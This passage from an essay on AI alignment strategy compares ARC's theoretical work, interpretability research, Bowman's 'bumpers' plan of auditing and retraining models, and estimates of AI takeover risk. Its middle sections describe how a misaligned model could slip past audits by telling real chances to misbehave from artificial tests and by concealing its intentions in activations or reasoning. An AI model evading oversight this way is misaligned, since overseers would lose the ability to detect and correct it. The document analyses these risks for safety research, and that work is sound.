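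Nanda and Gao both work at AI laboratories, so this dispute does not divide theorists from experimenters. Christiano considers ambitious interpretability quite similar to ARC's plan when it aims for solutions strong enough to train against, though he thinks ARC's version is more likely to succeed. After the debate, ARC released AlgZoo and criticised ambitious interpretability researchers for partially understanding enormous models instead of fully understanding slightly complex ones. Nanda and colleagues distrust tiny models because the quirks of such models may not carry over to leading systems. Neither group now requires people to understand a model completely. DeepMind accepts partial understanding if it helps with a task, and ARC wants a complete account but does not require anyone to read it.

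### Bowman's bumpers

Sam Bowman went further than the DeepMind team and argued that AI developers should plan to manage without deep understanding. In Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), he compares safeguards to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. The plan is a loop:

1. Fine-tune a model with current methods.
2. Audit it in several ways at once, for example with interpretability tools and with prompts that take it out of its usual role as an assistant.
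3. If there are signs of misalignment, find the approximate cause, return to an earlier point in training and try again.
4. Release the model once the signs have gone, keep monitoring it, and go back to step 3 if a serious warning appears.

Bowman thinks theory won't become useful soon enough. He doubts that anyone will soon be able to predict reliably whether a particular attempt to align a model will succeed. He concedes that his plan largely gives up on principled arguments that would justify high confidence in a model's safety. But he expects about half a dozen good safeguards to catch any dangerous model of roughly expert human ability. To escape them all, a model would have to tell real opportunities to misbehave from many artificial ones, without ever revealing its intentions in its activations or its written reasoning.

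Repeating the loop makes it less reliable, because each round gives a misaligned model another chance to pass. Suppose 90% of attempts produce an aligned model, which always passes, and 1% produce a misaligned model that also passes. The first model to pass will then be misaligned about 1% of the time. If only 10% of attempts produce an aligned model, and 1% still produce a misaligned one that passes, the figure rises to about 9%. Bowman thinks a developer with an excellent and varied set of safeguards might repeat the loop thousands of times without much harm, but with only two or three, a handful of repetitions could be enough to fail.

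Extra safeguards help only if they fail on different models. Six safeguards that each miss 30% of misaligned models would together miss fewer than one in a thousand if their failures were independent, and 30% if they all missed the same ones. Bowman expects the failures to be largely independent. Christiano expects many current methods to fail together once people can no longer recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out. This is probably the most important factual disagreement between them. Auditing games could provide some evidence if researchers recorded which planted flaws each tool misses.

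Bowman expects his plan's two main assumptions, that developers can align a model by trial and error and that they can detect failures, to weaken once AI is substantially superhuman. Deeper research may then be necessary, and he hopes that earlier AI systems will do much of it. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) also recommends many layers of defence and rejects the idea that a single insight will solve the problem. But it predicts that there will be no clear gap between the arrival of AI that can do expert research and the large-scale deployment of powerful agents. Without such a gap, the research Bowman is counting on would have to happen while the systems it concerned were already in use.

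### Different standards for different jobs

A third view is that the two standards should stay separate. A company deciding next week whether to release a model cannot wait for a theorem, so it has to use whatever works on its tests. A backup in case those methods fail needs a basis other than those tests. Using one standard for both would be a mistake, because every method in the auditing games would fail the worst-case standard, and ARC's work on rare outputs would have ended under a strict empirical standard in 2024, when importance sampling outperformed ARC's own method.

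Christiano's current position is close to this. He sees a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. In that case, he thinks, today's alignment research will have given researchers months or years to find another approach, and ARC's is the most promising single backup. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years could cut the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for instance from 20% to 19.6%. He also gives one of the main arguments against joining ARC, which is that in the other 70–80% of cases, existing methods could work in principle but people might still lose control by applying them badly.

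Irving wants a range of approaches for a different reason. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he observes that safety researchers inside AI companies tend to choose from a fairly narrow set of strategies. He attributes this partly to their preference for research that needs access to the most advanced models, and partly to culture and some groupthink. When he left Google DeepMind, he believed most of the safety research he would want to do belonged inside a company, a view he now calls "a bad take". He is leaving AISI to start a nonprofit that will pursue several bets on alignment, none of which he considers very likely to work on its own.

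One outside critic of ARC has suggested a standard between the two. Successful theories in physics continue to hold when a system changes a little, even though they do not cover every imaginable system. A theory of neural networks could likewise assume that real networks have a certain property, as long as they do have it and further training could not remove it without anyone noticing. Finding such assumptions would require theorists to work much more closely with people who study trained models, which a strict division of labour would discourage.

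A backup also has to be ready in time. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026, Christiano said that if development does not slow down, the chance of superintelligence within a year is about one in three. By his timetable, ARC could need much of that year to find out whether its approach is failing, and turning a successful approach into a usable method would take longer. ARC is hiring someone to automate as much of its research as possible.
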